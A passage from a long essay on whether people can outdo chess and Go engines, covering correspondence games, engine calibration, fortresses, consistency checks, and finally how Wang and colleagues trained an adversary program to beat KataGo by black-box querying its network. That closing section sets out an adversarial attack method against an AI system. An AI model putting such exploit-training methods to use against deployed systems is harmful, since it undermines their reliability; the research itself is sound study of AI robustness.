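Edwards had an unusual advantage in finding this bishop sacrifice because he had written a book on the type. Lobanov realized on move 14 that he could not survive the main line, so he gave up a knight for two pawns and lost in 56 moves. Soon afterwards, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different 12th move.

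The engine evaluated the right position correctly once it was given that position. It had divided its time badly among the possible moves, and Edwards corrected this by directing its search. This still counts as naming a better move, because a player who followed the engine, even after days of calculation, would have played something else. Something similar happened in a 2014 semi-final against Trygve Hagen, when Edwards walked his king to the queenside in the middle of the game. The engines rated the plan highly only when he gave them positions from much later in it.

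A player can also reject an engine's first choice without showing that it was wrong. In 2016, in the round before the final, Edwards faced Arild Haugen in a well-known line where engines favoured the pawn move 9.a3. Edwards played 9.Nd1 to beat this particular opponent, because Haugen had faced it before and Edwards had prepared an improvement on the earlier game. He admits that the resulting positions were not yet winning for him. He won the game, but 9.a3 may still have been the best move against perfect defence.

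### The plan that ran out of moves

The third game, against the Russian Sergey Osipov, comes from the world championship final that Edwards won. He chose an opening that kept most of the pieces on the board behind fixed pawns, then looked for a plan that would take dozens of moves. He wanted to force Black's b-pawn to advance step by step from b6 to b3. With the queenside closed, White could hide his king there, line up both rooks on the g-file and break through on the kingside.

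Edwards decided where each piece belonged, then had the engine evaluate the position he was aiming for. The evaluation confirmed that White would be winning there, but he could not use the engine to find the way to that position. During the manoeuvres it scored White about 0.3 pawns ahead and gave more than a dozen moves the same score. Edwards let it run for five days or more on every move, but the results did not help him.

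Chess rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Edwards needed 38 such moves to make Black push the pawn one square, to b5. He believed he could also force it to b4, but not within the 50-move limit. So he opened the position another way, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

In notes that Tomas reposted on a computer chess forum (*32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*), Edwards calls the 38-move manoeuvre a sequence that no computer would consider or find. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the engine made a mistake. If a dozen moves all lead to a draw, they should get the same score. The engine also evaluated the target position as winning, so it differed from Edwards only on whether White could reach that position, which he could not do within the rules. Edwards thinks he must have missed a win somewhere,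 but he has not found one.

Tomas also gives a reason to be cautious about such claims. Old discussions on chess sites contain many cases where people spent dozens of hours arguing against an engine such as Fritz 10 to prove a win, but Stockfish 15 quickly refutes their analysis. When Edwards ran his favourites among his own old correspondence games through neural-network engines, he likewise found serious errors in almost all of them.

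He now thinks that such engines have made it nearly impossible to win the way he did against Cruzado Duenas and Lobanov. He says those wins date from before neural networks, and that people's main remaining hope may be to exploit small advantages by manoeuvring slowly behind fixed pawns, as he tried to do against Osipov.

### Leko's refutation and Nakamura's defeat

Correspondence players have days to check an idea. Two well-known cases from faster chess are less clear evidence of what a grandmaster can do at the board than they first seem.

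On 7 October 2004 Vladimir Kramnik, the defending champion, played the eighth game of his world championship match against Peter Leko in Brissago, Switzerland. Kramnik quickly played moves he had prepared at home, including a queen sacrifice that gave him a pawn close to promotion on the a-file. Leko, who had used much more time, answered with 25...Qd3, starting an attack on the white king that forced Kramnik to resign seven moves later. People sometimes cite the game as a human refutation of computer analysis.

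The New York Sun's *Homework*, a chess column from the time, took this view, claiming that the position was too complicated for a machine and that computer analysis "proves" White is winning. But in an email exchange included in ChessBase's *Game 8* (2004), the commentator Mig Greengard wrote that the engine Fritz found the refutation in 20 seconds, though for a few minutes it had trouble with one line in which White promotes his pawn with check and still loses. The two accounts may be partly compatible if the columnist stopped the engine early.

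Mathias Feist, one of Fritz's programmers, guessed that Kramnik's team had stopped its analysis too soon or that Kramnik had mixed up two lines. Kramnik gave a different explanation in an interview, which ChessBase published in translation as *What did Vladimir say?* (2004). He said his team had prepared another 22nd move. Just before leaving for the game, they noticed the one he played but had no time to study it. Kramnik saw 25...Qd3 at the board but assumed that the computer had already checked the line and that he could not be losing.

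Leko found a strong move that an engine would also have found, against Kramnik, who wrongly believed that an engine had approved his position. It was a remarkable achievement at the board, but it is better evidence of the danger of trusting an analysis nobody has done than of any weakness in Fritz. Kramnik drew the match 7–7 and kept his title.

The other case is a four-game match in August 2014 between Stockfish and Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world. Stockfish won 3–1. Klein's *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* reports that Nakamura had an engine's help in only two of the games. In the other two he played alone but started with an extra pawn. The engine he used was an older version of Rybka, rated about 200 points below Stockfish. It ran on a 2008 laptop, while Stockfish ran on a modern eight-core machine. The organizers did not let Stockfish use an opening library or endgame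 databases. Nitro's announcement, *Nakamura vs Stockfish, public match 8/23*, gives the time control as 45 minutes a game plus 30 seconds per move.

Nakamura drew one of the assisted games and lost the other. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points below the opponent scores 0.24 points a game on average, or about half a point in two games. Nakamura therefore scored about what we might expect from Rybka playing alone, although two games are far too few to measure what he contributed.

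In the assisted game he lost, Nakamura had closed the position and seemed safe. If he had waited, Stockfish might have weakened its own position to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule, as engines had done against him before. But Rybka calculated that White was preparing a breakthrough and was nearly a pawn ahead, so Nakamura advanced his f-pawn on move 115. This left holes around his king, and he resigned on move 147. His losing decision followed a weaker engine's advice rather than overruling it, though we don't know that waiting would have saved the game.

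### Why overruling usually fails

Edwards's best moves show that engines made mistakes a person could correct, but not that people who overruled engines scored more points by doing so. A person who disagrees with an engine has to be right about the position and also pick a better move, and he does not know in advance which of his disagreements will lead to one.

Let c be the number of times a person correctly overrules the engine and g the average gain in points each time. Let w be the number of wrong overrides and k the average cost of each. Then overruling pays only if

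c × g > w × k

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engine makes one real mistake in 200 positions. A person replaces ten of its moves with his own and has a 50% chance of catching the mistake. A correct override gains 0.1 points on average, and a wrong one loses 0.03. He can expect to make half a correct override and nine and a half wrong ones, gaining 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 points and losing 9.5 × 0.03 = 0.285. He therefore ends up 0.235 points worse off on average than if he had followed the engine every time.

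In this example, a correct override gains more than three times as many points as a wrong one loses, and the person catches half of the engine's mistakes, which would be impressive. He still loses points overall because the mistakes are so rare. To break even, he would need about 23% of his overrides to be correct, but only 5% are. With the same chance of catching the mistake, he could overrule the engine only about twice in the 200 positions without losing points. As engines improve, they make fewer mistakes, so a person whose judgement stays the same will do worse by overruling them.

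Edwards improved these odds by checking his ideas before he played them. If the person in the example could test each override and discard nine out of ten wrong ones without losing any correct one, the expected loss from wrong overrides would fall from 0.285 to 0.0285 points, and overruling the engine would gain points on average. A grandmaster with a few minutes left usually can't test moves this way.

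Published examples also overstate how often such corrections succeed, because players like to annotate games in which they found a better move than the engine and have less reason to publish ideas that the engine refuted after an hour. We would need both the successes and the failures to calculate a success rate, and Edwards doesn't say how many of his own ideas he rejected or how many engine moves he should have followed.

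### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

Strong players often disagree with an engine because its move goes against principles they have learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that conflict with such principles and tested whether top grandmasters could learn those ideas (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

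They represented each idea, or concept, as a direction in the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes from a position. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with weaker lines from its own tree search. Let z⁺ be the network's internal numbers at some point in the chosen line, z⁻ those at the same point in a weaker line, and v the concept. They looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

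v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step of the compared lines. The concept is thus something that the chosen plan has more of than its alternatives do. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

Most of the directions found this way were useless or already familiar. The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because positions from human games could account for them equally well as positions from AlphaZero's games.

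Four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles took part in the study. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
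| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5 and retreated to e3 only after Black attacked it with a pawn. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's defenses, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. A strong player who saw only the move to g5 could easily take it for a time-wasting mistake and overrule it.

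The study is small and had no comparison group that practised on other puzzles, so the grandmasters may have learned to expect strange moves in general rather than any particular concept. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so the experiment could not have detected positions where the grandmaster was right and the program wrong. It does show that some of the world's best players, when they disagreed with AlphaZero, could learn from a few examples to choose its moves in new positions.

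### Go players after AlphaGo

Go professionals have learned from engines on a larger scale. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, reports that Choi and colleagues found little change in the quality of individual Go decisions until a free engine based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players improved most. In a study by Shin and colleagues, also covered in the review, Go players serving in the Korean army were something close to a control group. They had no access to the engine and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

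Professional Go players' style has changed too. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, examined professional games from 1980 to 2026 and used KataGo to measure how strongly the fates of groups and contested areas depend on one another. A high value means the players have left much of the board unsettled. The measure was stable until 2007, peaked in 2016–2019 and has since stayed above its old level, close to that of engines. However, the rise began long before AlphaGo, and the measure describes style rather than strength, since beginners score higher than professionals.

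Openings changed less than many players expected. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds a burst of change in 2018 that was brief and modest by the standards of the game's history. The improvement in decision quality is therefore better evidence that engines have corrected human play, particularly because players without access to engines did not improve in this way.

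### What these games show about naming a better move

The second test is whether a person can name a better move than the engine's. Around 2017 an expert could, at least occasionally, if he had days to think and an engine to check his ideas. The bishop move against Lobanov is the best evidence, because the engine that had rejected it later confirmed it. Those engines were therefore not fully efficient relative to Edwards with his computer.

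The games do not show that he could do this regularly, and the definition of instrumental efficiency requires more than an occasional success. They also include no confirmed case against a neural-network engine, because the plan against Osipov never produced a move demonstrably better than the engine's. The evidence is weaker still for an unaided player at the board, because Fritz could find Leko's move in seconds.

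## Engine evaluations accepted as final, and where they are wrong

A person can doubt an engine's evaluation without having a better move to suggest. The third test is whether people can predict where its evaluations are wrong. People usually don't try. Players resign and organizers stop games because of an engine's score.

### Resigning as a refusal to bet

A losing player who continues is betting that the evaluation is wrong or that his opponent will slip. Let p be his chance of saving the game, g what he would gain by saving it, and c the cost of playing on, mainly in time. Resigning makes sense if

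p × g < c

A player who resigns because of an engine's score treats the engine as epistemically efficient relative to himself, at least in that position. If he expected the score to be too pessimistic, he could gain by playing on.

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned Go from self-play alone, resigned training games to save computing time. DeepMind set the threshold for resigning automatically, aiming for fewer than 5% of the resigned games to be ones the program could have won. To measure this error rate, DeepMind switched off resignation in 10% of the games, or 2,500 in each batch of 25,000, and checked how often the side that would have resigned went on to win.

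The designers accepted that up to one resignation in twenty might be a mistake, and they could measure the rate by letting some games continue past the point of resignation. But both sides were copies of the same program, so this check could easily miss an error that both copies shared.

### Rules that end games on a score

Organizers of engine tournaments have written similar judgements into their rules. In late 2018, the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) awarded a win if both engines scored one side at least 10 pawns ahead for five moves in a row. From move 35 on, a game counted as a draw if both scores had stayed within 0.08 pawns of zero for five moves. Any capture or pawn move restarted the count for a draw.

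The organizers dropped the rule for wins in Season 20, which began in November 2020. According to *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20*, decisive games then continued until checkmate or until six pieces remained, when a database gave the exact result. The organizers kept the draw rule but widened its band to 0.15.

In *TCEC*, the forum user MikeGL (2021) objected to one of these draws. The rule had ended a game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, after White's 44th move. Stockfish had evaluated the position at 0.00 since move 36, but Leela, playing White, still evaluated it at 0.10 to 0.14 in its own favour. Uri Blass replied that a game scored at 0.00 is not necessarily a draw, because the players can still make mistakes. Alayan Feh thought that neither engine had any chance of winning from there, and that very few stopped games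 would have ended differently. Neither user gave figures. To settle the question, someone would have to play out a sample of the stopped games, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero's resignations.

The rule still ends a large share of games. In Season 28, it ended 41.3% of games in the opening league (*Season 28 entrance league statistics*, 2025) and 48.9% in a higher division (*Season 28 league 2 statistics*, 2025). These games made up about 75% and 81% of all draws in the two leagues, respectively.

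Even an exact evaluation of a position can give the wrong result if it assumes different rules from those of the game. In *Cursed win at TCEC*, forum members discuss two games that the tournament awarded as wins because its endgame database ignored the fifty-move rule. The engines used databases that accounted for the rule.

Stockfish's developers stop their test games more readily. Under the settings in Stockfish's *Running Fastchess*, an engine loses once it scores its own position at −6.00 or worse for three moves in a row. From move 34, a game is a draw if both engines' scores stay within 0.20 of zero for eight moves. These rules save a great deal of computing, but they can hide faults. If a change left the engine unable to finish off won positions, the tests would still count many of them as wins.

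People also defer to these scores. Edwards chose his plan against Osipov partly because an engine scored the target position as winning. Chess broadcasts show a bar beside the board that moves with an engine's score, so a beginner can see that a grandmaster has blundered before any commentator explains why. Websites use Stockfish's scores to label moves as blunders or brilliancies, though Stockfish itself does not produce those labels.

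This behaviour shows that people rarely expect to do better than the engine, but it is weak evidence that they couldn't do better. A viewer with no other way to judge a position would trust the evaluation bar even if grandmasters could often correct it.

### From a score to a probability

To judge whether an evaluation is wrong, we need to know what it predicts. Chess engines traditionally measured advantage in pawns, but Stockfish's neural network depends much less on material than older evaluations did, so its developers tied the scale to results. According to Stockfish's documentation, +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. The developers derive these figures from games Stockfish plays against itself, with one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds a move.

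For a score s, the chances of a win, a loss and a draw are

W(s) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − s)/b))

L(s) = W(−s)

D(s) = 1 − W(s) − L(s)

where b sets how steeply the chance of winning rises around +1.00. The developers' latest fit, which appears in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), gives b = 0.199 for positions with 58 of the original 78 points of material on the board. A pawn counts as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine.

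Suppose Stockfish scores White at +0.50. White's chance of winning is then 1/(1 + e^((1 − 0.5)/0.199)), or about 7.5%. The chance of losing is about 0.05%, which leaves 92.4% for a draw. White's expected score is 0.075 + 0.924/2 = 0.537 points, only 0.037 more than in an equal position.

These figures describe Stockfish against itself. *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a forum question, quotes the formula that Lichess applies to human games:

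expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.368 × s))

Lichess based it on games between players rated about 2300. The two curves diverge quickly.

| Score | Stockfish wins | Draw | Expected score, Stockfish against itself | Expected score, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 54% | 55% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 59% |
| +1.50 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 96% | 63% |
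| +3.00 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 100% | 75% |

In a game between two people, the player ahead needs an evaluation of about +3.00 to expect to score the 75% that Stockfish would at +1.00. A grandmaster's failure to win from +1.50 is therefore not evidence that Stockfish misjudged the position. The same caution applies to Go, where AlphaGo Zero's win rate represents the share of games the program would win against itself from a given position, as dfan explains in *On the accuracy of winrates*.

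A single number can also describe different kinds of position. Until July 2019, Leela counted a draw as half a win, so an estimate of 50% could mean a certain draw or a position that each side would win half the time. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) identifies this ambiguity as the problem with a single probability of winning and describes a network that predicts wins, draws and losses separately.

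### When people recalibrate the engine

The fit of 1 September 2026 corrected Stockfish scores that had understated the leading side's advantage. The developers used 109 million positions from about two million games played by Stockfish versions from the second half of August. A displayed score of +0.78 corresponded to a 50% chance of winning, so it should have been +1.00. If the old curve was as steep as the new one, the displayed score had implied a chance of about 25%. The previous correction, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026) records for January, was much smaller and in the opposite direction.

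Before the September correction, anyone who had analyzed those games could have predicted that Stockfish's displayed chances of winning were too low. This technically meets the definition of an epistemic inefficiency, but it did not affect the engine's choice of moves, because the correction changes only the displayed numbers.

According to a comment under Arbital's article on efficiency, a superintelligence would not make errors of this kind if it corrected any bias it knew about and predicted its own remaining errors better than people can. Stockfish does not meet the second condition. It cannot study its own record, so its developers do that with a separate program and then update the scale.

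The rules that stop test games also introduce errors into the calibration. In *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, Feh noted that the test system recorded a win once the score had stayed beyond 4.00 for a few moves, even if the game would have ended in a draw. The limit is now 6.00, but if Stockfish is defending a drawn position that it wrongly scores at −6.00, the system still records a loss after three moves, and the next calibration counts the score as correct.

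### Wrong evaluations and predictable ones

An evaluation can be badly wrong even when no one could have predicted the direction of the error. KataGo's opening books for the small 9×9 Go board are an example. Each book stores evaluations of millions of positions, and the evaluations improve as the program spends more computing time on them. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a new edition with about 70% more data than the last.

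Most opening lines evaluated as drawn in the earlier edition kept that evaluation in the new one. Some other evaluations changed a lot, and many deep in the tree flipped from winning to losing. Changes went in both directions, and one move that had looked clearly worse than the alternatives became a possible draw. The maintainer knew of no major opening line refuted in the new edition.

The old evaluations of the flipped positions were wrong, but this does not make KataGo inefficient. If an estimate is well calibrated, its present value equals the average of the values that further computing might produce. Suppose KataGo gives a move a 10% chance of winning, and more computing will show it to be either lost or won. If it proves lost in nine cases out of ten, the average is

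0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

Everyone can know in advance that the estimate will usually fall, but nobody can profit from this because the rare rises are nine times as large as the falls. To profit, an observer would have to predict the estimate's average error, not just whether it will rise or fall.

The announcement contains a hint that someone might have managed this. Many of the large swings affected moves that the old book had rated close to a draw, even though their estimated scores in points looked suspiciously poor. A careful reader could have guessed that these moves would lose. But the maintainer doesn't say how often that guess would have been right, and the warning came from another of KataGo's own estimates, which a program could also learn to use.

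### Fortresses and the Penrose position

In some chess positions, people can tell in which direction an engine's evaluation is wrong. One example is a fortress, where the side with less material has a defence that the opponent cannot break through. A person may see that no pawn can move and no attacking piece can get through, and conclude that the game is a draw, but engines tend to score the position as better, or even winning, for the side with more material.

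In 2017, the Penrose Institute published an extreme example, a drawn position that chess programs of the time scored as an overwhelming win for Black. White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Black's queen and rooks are stuck among his own pawns and cannot move unless White captures something. All three black bishops move on dark squares, while every white pawn stands on a light one. White can therefore move his king between light squares indefinitely, and Black can never attack it.

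Black still has his queen, rooks and bishops in every position the search reaches. If the evaluation mostly counts material, all these positions get about the same score, and searching ten or twenty moves further changes nothing.

The mistake would become clear only at the end of the game. Black can keep rearranging his bishops to avoid repeating the position three times, so the draw may come only under the fifty-move rule, 100 half-moves later. According to Stockfish's documentation, version 15.1 examined about 1.5 moves per half-move on average in a search 50 half-moves deep, because it discards most moves early. That is 1.5^50, or about 600 million positions. A search of 100 half-moves at the same rate would require 1.5^100, about 4 × 10^17. Blocked positions need less searching than this suggests, because the same arrangements recur and the engine can reuse its results, but the draw is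 still a very long way off.

Less extreme positions cause milder forms of the same error. In Edwards's game against Cruzado Duenas, for example, engines favored winning an extra pawn that was useless. When an engine keeps showing a large advantage for dozens of moves while neither side makes progress, a person has good reason to think the score is too high.

Neural networks could in principle learn to recognize fortresses, because they do not have to count material. Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how well they do this in *Diversifying AI* (2023). They turned AlphaZero into a team of players that shared one network, with an extra input that selected the player. They trained the players to behave differently from one another and used a planning method to choose the most promising of their ideas. The team solved more puzzles than the ordinary AlphaZero, including Penrose positions,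 and was 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of 57% against it.

The experiment shows that AlphaZero still had blind spots and that a more varied set of similar players could partly cover them. It did not test whether people could add anything to the team. The freestyle amateurs who compared several engines in 2005 may have benefited from the same kind of variety.

Current engines are much stronger than earlier ones, but there is little evidence of how much better they judge fortresses. Next Chess Move tested the Stockfish version of 1 September 2026 in 500 games against Stockfish 15, from 2022. The new version won 223, drew 234 and lost 43, a lead of about 131 Elo points, but such games seldom depend on recognizing a fortress. The developers' own tests may hide improvements there, because a defender that wrongly evaluates its position at −6.00 loses before it can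 prove the draw. The rating given for Stockfish in the essay with the blocked position suggests that the fault persisted into the era of neural networks. There appears to be no published test of the 2026 engines on a large collection of fortresses.

### Engines that contradict themselves

Researchers can show that an evaluation is wrong without knowing the correct one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compares an engine's scores for pairs of positions that must have the same value. If the scores differ widely, at least one is wrong.

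They ran four such checks on Leela. When a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. The evaluation should also barely change after the engine's own recommended move, since it already assumes best play. If White and Black swap setups and the turn swaps with them, the evaluation for the player to move should stay the same. In positions without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation either.

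Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, which it gave on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). A difference of 0.5 on this scale is a quarter of a point in expected score.

| Check | Positions | Difference over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
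| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but rotating or mirroring a position changed the estimated chance of winning by as much as 69%. In a position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and put his chance of winning at 68%. The move allowed White to force mate, and once it was played, the estimate dropped to zero.

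The first row of the table makes Leela look worse than it would in normal play. That row uses randomly generated positions with the same four pieces for each side and no pawns, which seldom arise in master games. It also uses the largest difference among seven transformations of each board, which gave Leela several chances to fail on each position. The other rows use positions from a database of real games.

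Someone who has an engine's contradictory evaluations of a position and its mirror image can often estimate the position's value better than someone who has only one of them. Suppose Leela scores a position at 0.8 and its mirror image at 0.2. If neither orientation is more reliable, the best guess is their average, 0.5, and the first score is probably too high. A person who runs the engine on both boards can therefore predict the direction of some errors, although he needs the engine to do so. AlphaGo Zero's search already used a similar trick, presenting each new Go position to the network in a randomly chosen rotation or reflection.

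More search reduced the contradictions slowly. Fluri and colleagues found that searching eight times as many positions per evaluation cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, a trend close to a power law. If it continued, eliminating 99% of the failures would take 160 to 6,000 times as much search. They also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that cause the largest contradictions. At 1,600 positions per evaluation, it found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

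These figures describe a 2023 Leela network with far less search than it gets in a tournament. Current engines probably give inconsistent evaluations less often, but the trend is slow enough that some inconsistencies probably remain. As with fortresses, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the tests on 2026 engines.

Two engines can also evaluate the same position very differently. In the final of TCEC's Season 20, the evaluations of Stockfish and Leela were far apart in four of the games that Stockfish won. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* notes no comparable disagreement in Leela's wins. A spectator who trusted Stockfish's evaluations over Leela's would have been right in all four games. If this pattern held generally, people could use Stockfish to predict errors in Leela's evaluations, but four games chosen after the results were known cannot establish that.

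### The search for a chess counterpart to the Go exploit

A fortress or a random position without pawns that an engine misjudges is of little use to an opponent who cannot reach it in a game. In Go, the program that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won more than 97% of its games from an empty board. A chess counterpart would be a method for repeatedly beating a full-strength engine from the starting position. Memorizing one game the engine lost would not be enough, because an engine running on several processor threads may choose different moves the next time.

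The most direct attempt came from a forum user, Cscuile (2018). *Anti-Stockfish Leela Project* proposed training a version of Leela against Stockfish. Stockfish would not learn, but it would start with little search and get more as the network improved. Cscuile expected the trained network to play poorly against other engines, but hoped it would expose flaws in Stockfish's evaluation that the developers could fix.

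Some participants thought the idea was confused. One argued that there is no such thing as an anti-Stockfish style and that the only way to beat the best engine is to play better chess. Another replied that if Stockfish plays closed positions badly, its opponent should prefer an equal closed position to a slightly better open one. A Stockfish developer gave a more extreme example, in which a version of Stockfish had a bug that made it resign whenever its opponent allowed mate in one. The network would then learn to allow mate in one and would lose to every other opponent.

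These replies are sound in principle, but experiments are needed to show whether Stockfish has a weakness large enough to exploit. Cscuile trained the network, called AntiFish, and it won at least one striking game. Pete reports in *Stockfish Wins Computer Chess Championship Bullet; 'Escalation' Next* that Stockfish evaluated its position as clearly better from move 15 to move 21 of a fast game and then lost, although it won the match.

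Version 1.0 followed in February 2019, after training on 233,620 games. In the discussion of *AntiFish 1.0 (Mark 289)* (Cscuile, 2019), a tester reported that an earlier version had so far done exactly as well against Stockfish as the ordinary Leela network it was based on. The special training was aimed at Stockfish but had apparently not improved results against it. However, the training set was only about as large as nine of AlphaGo Zero's batches, so a better-funded attempt might have done better.

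Other evidence is indirect. The attackers that Timbers and colleagues trained also failed against their stronger chess programs, though those were well below Stockfish's level. In *Can Humans Evolve to Beat the Engines* (2025), Berger and others discussed whether someone could find a flaw like KataGo's in chess engines. Jef Kaan thought not, because correspondence players have already analyzed all the relevant openings and unusual first moves don't work either. He mentioned a reward of "ten grand" for a winning line for White that nobody could refute.

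The prize in Kaan's challenge requires a line that wins against every defence, which would mean that chess is not a draw. This is a stricter test than necessary, because an exploit only has to work against one engine and may contain moves that a better opponent would punish. The correspondence results are more relevant, since players on both sides used engines and hardly anyone found a way to win. But most of those players were trying to play good moves rather than to provoke a known error.

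Stockfish sometimes loses to other engines. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that it won 41 games, drew 36 and lost 23 in the 2026 final. The games began from openings that favoured one side, so the losses do not show how to beat Stockfish from the normal starting position.

No public record shows anyone repeatedly beating a modern chess engine that has plenty of time by exploiting positions it misjudges. One reason may be that chess allows draws. When Stockfish evaluates a position at 0.00, almost 99% of its games against itself from there are drawn, so an opponent who gains a little from a misjudged position still doesn't win. Go under the usual rules has almost no draws, and a small misjudgement can decide the game.

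Blocked positions probably give a person the best chance of exploiting an engine's evaluation errors. An engine that overrates its chances there may weaken its own position to avoid a draw, as older engines did against Nakamura. There seems to be no evidence that a person can still beat Stockfish this way.

### Whether people can predict the errors

The answer to the third test depends heavily on the domain. If the domain is all legal chess positions, people can predict some engine errors and explain why they occur, so the engines that make them are not epistemically efficient relative to humanity. The Penrose position alone showed this for the programs of 2017. In positions from ordinary games between strong players, nobody has shown that people can regularly predict and explain engine errors.

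An engine can be well calibrated across millions of games and still misjudge certain kinds of position. Among positions scored at +1.00, Stockfish might win 30% of the blocked ones and 70% of the open ones, and still win half overall if the two were equally common. Anyone who could tell them apart would know which scores were too high. In a fair test, a strong player would pick positions from real games where he expected the engine to be too optimistic, and engines would then play them to the end, without ending any game early because of the score.

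## The program trained to beat the Go engine KataGo

In 2022 Wang and colleagues found a way to beat the Go engine KataGo at full strength, repeatedly and from the starting position. They found it by training a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo, rather than by studying Go. Nobody has published a comparable method for beating a chess engine.

### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board, which usually has 19 lines in each direction. Stones do not move once placed. Neighbouring stones of one colour, joined along the lines, form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes its stones off the board.

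A group becomes safe by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but a stone placed in the first would have no liberties. Players call a group dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while its stones are still on the board.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player gets a point for every stone they have on the board and every empty intersection that only their stones surround. In these experiments, White also received 6.5 points as compensation for moving second, and the half point rules out draws.

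Before counting, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. If they disagree, they can play on to settle it. Programs usually use the Tromp–Taylor rules, which need no agreement because every stone left on the board counts as alive. An empty area touching stones of both colours belongs to nobody. KataGo's version makes one exception, removing enemy stones from inside any group the opponent could not capture even if its owner passed for the rest of the game.

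### How strong KataGo is

KataGo began as an attempt to reduce the computation needed for self-play training. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo overtook Facebook's engine ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs), while ELF had needed thousands for two weeks. An earlier version of ELF had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30.

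KataGo's training continued for years, later on volunteers' computers. Wang and colleagues attacked a network that had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days to train. To estimate its strength, they assumed that ELF with 80,000 visits would win at least 90% of its games against the best human. They then used games between engines to place KataGo on the same rating scale as the top human player, who had 3845 points. Without search, the network was rated about 2738, the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits, KataGo was rated about 4500, and the Elo formula gives the best human an expected score of about 2% against it.

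The first assumption is slightly generous, because a record of 20 wins in 20 games is compatible with a true winning rate as low as 83%. The estimate also assumes that ratings are transitive, meaning that results against one opponent predict results against others. This assumption fails badly for the adversary, but is probably safe enough for opponents who are just trying to play well.

### Training a program against one opponent

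The adversary's training resembled KataGo's own self-play, except that its opponent, a finished KataGo network, did not learn from its losses.

Wang and colleagues let the adversary submit any position to KataGo's network and see its output, as anyone who has downloaded the engine can do. They did not let it use the network's weights, the numbers set during training, so it could not start as a copy of KataGo. It started from random weights, which also made it more likely to find unusual strategies than to become a slightly better ordinary player. Its small network needed about a fiftieth of the computation KataGo's network did to evaluate a position.

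The adversary trained only on data from its own turns. If it had also trained on KataGo's turns, it would have partly learned to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's tree search also differed from the usual kind. An engine normally uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, which would be a mistake here because KataGo plays very differently from the adversary. When the search reached a position with KataGo to move, the adversary instead sampled a reply from KataGo's policy head. On its own turns, it chose moves by the usual rule.

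The faster model of KataGo is exact when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo when it searches. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search every time KataGo is to move inside the adversary's tree. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary's search then takes about 4,096 times as much computation, so the researchers mostly used the faster version, with 600 visits for the adversary.

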